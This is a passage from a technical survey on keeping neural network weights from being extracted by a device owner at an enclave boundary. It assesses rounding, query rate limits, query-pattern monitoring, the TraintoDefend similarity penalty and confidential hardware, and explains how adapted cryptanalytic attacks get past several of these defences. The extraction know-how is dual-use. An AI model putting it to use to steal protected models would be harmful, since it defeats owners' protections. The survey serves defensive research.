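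Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Noman and others in which rounding models' outputs disrupted the original cryptanalytic attack, but an adapted attack recovered the models by comparing outputs over longer intervals. Rounding outputs is therefore not a general defence, although the adapted attack might still fail if the whole network computes in 16 bits.

### Query limits

Shen and colleagues say that the only general defences against black-box attacks are authenticating queries and limiting their rate. A rate limit enforced on the device needs a counter that the owner can't reset, for example by restarting the enclave. The limit also has to allow normal use, which might be 30 runs a second for a camera application but only 1,000 a day for a document scanner. The table applies these two rates as limits to the earlier estimates for unprotected segments.

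| Segment | Crafted queries | At 30 per second | At 1,000 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 convolution, 64 channels, 14 × 14 map | 4 | Under a second | Within a day |
| Dense layer, 512 inputs | 513 | 17 seconds | Within a day |
| Dense layer, 25,088 inputs | 25,089 | 14 minutes | 25 days |
| One hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons | 525,312 | 4.9 hours | 1.4 years |

The last row assumes enough numerical precision and leaves out the search for thresholds. Even so, a query limit loose enough for video barely delays any of these attacks. A strict daily limit meaningfully delays the attack on the hidden ReLU layer but not the one on the convolution, and it does not distinguish crafted queries from natural ones.

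A system could also look for suspicious patterns in the queries. Shen and colleagues mention Prada, a defence against model stealing that monitors the distances between queries. At an enclave boundary, such a test might catch an owner who estimates slopes, because many of the activations would be almost identical. But consecutive video frames may be similar too, so the threshold would have to be loose enough to allow them.

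### Training neurons to be alike

A developer can also try to make the weights harder to recover without changing the boundary. Kurian and Aysu proposed this in TraintoDefend, which adds a penalty to the training loss for chosen pairs of neurons in the same layer:

loss = task loss + λ Σ |wᵢ − wⱼ|².

The penalty makes the two neurons' weight vectors more similar. If both neurons switch between the same two measurements, the gradient jump combines their weights, so an attacker can't recover either neuron's weights from it. The penalty adds no inference time, but a large coefficient λ may reduce accuracy. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected models within 48 hours.

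Wu and colleagues found that neurons with similar weights can switch at different inputs. For example, ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ + 1) and ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ + 1.1) have parallel thresholds 0.1 apart along h₁, so a small enough step can cross one without crossing the other. The existing attack could still measure such neurons separately, but it sometimes grouped measurements of different neurons as if they came from the same one. After Wu and colleagues corrected this, recovery of the first layer rose from 0 to 100 percent in all six protected networks, with a largest relative error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

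The networks were small classifiers of handwritten digits, and the attacker could read their raw numerical outputs. Similar neurons might be more of an obstacle in 16-bit arithmetic, where the owner can't take arbitrarily small steps. But if two neurons became identical, the owner could merge them and still have a functionally equivalent copy. The defence also does not protect a linear segment, and it offers no clear protection against a trained surrogate.

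### Larger enclaves and confidential GPUs

Putting the whole model inside the protected area removes the middle boundary, but many consumer devices still have too little protected memory for this. Saini and colleagues list only 16 to 64 MB for TrustZone, and SGX on client machines still has about as little as it did on early processors. AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Arm CCA protect whole virtual machines and offer gigabytes of memory, so their main limit is processor speed.

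A confidential GPU also addresses the speed problem by extending the protected area to the accelerator. According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, mature support is mostly limited to recent Nvidia server hardware. This hardware suits a company running a licensed model in its own data centre better than a developer shipping a model to phones.

When the whole model is protected, the owner can no longer write h or read g(h), but can still choose the model's input and see its output. This access is enough for the threshold attacks described earlier if the network has one hidden layer and returns raw numerical outputs. If the model is a deep classifier that returns only labels, the owner has to reach each hidden layer through the layers before it and can learn about them only from the labels.
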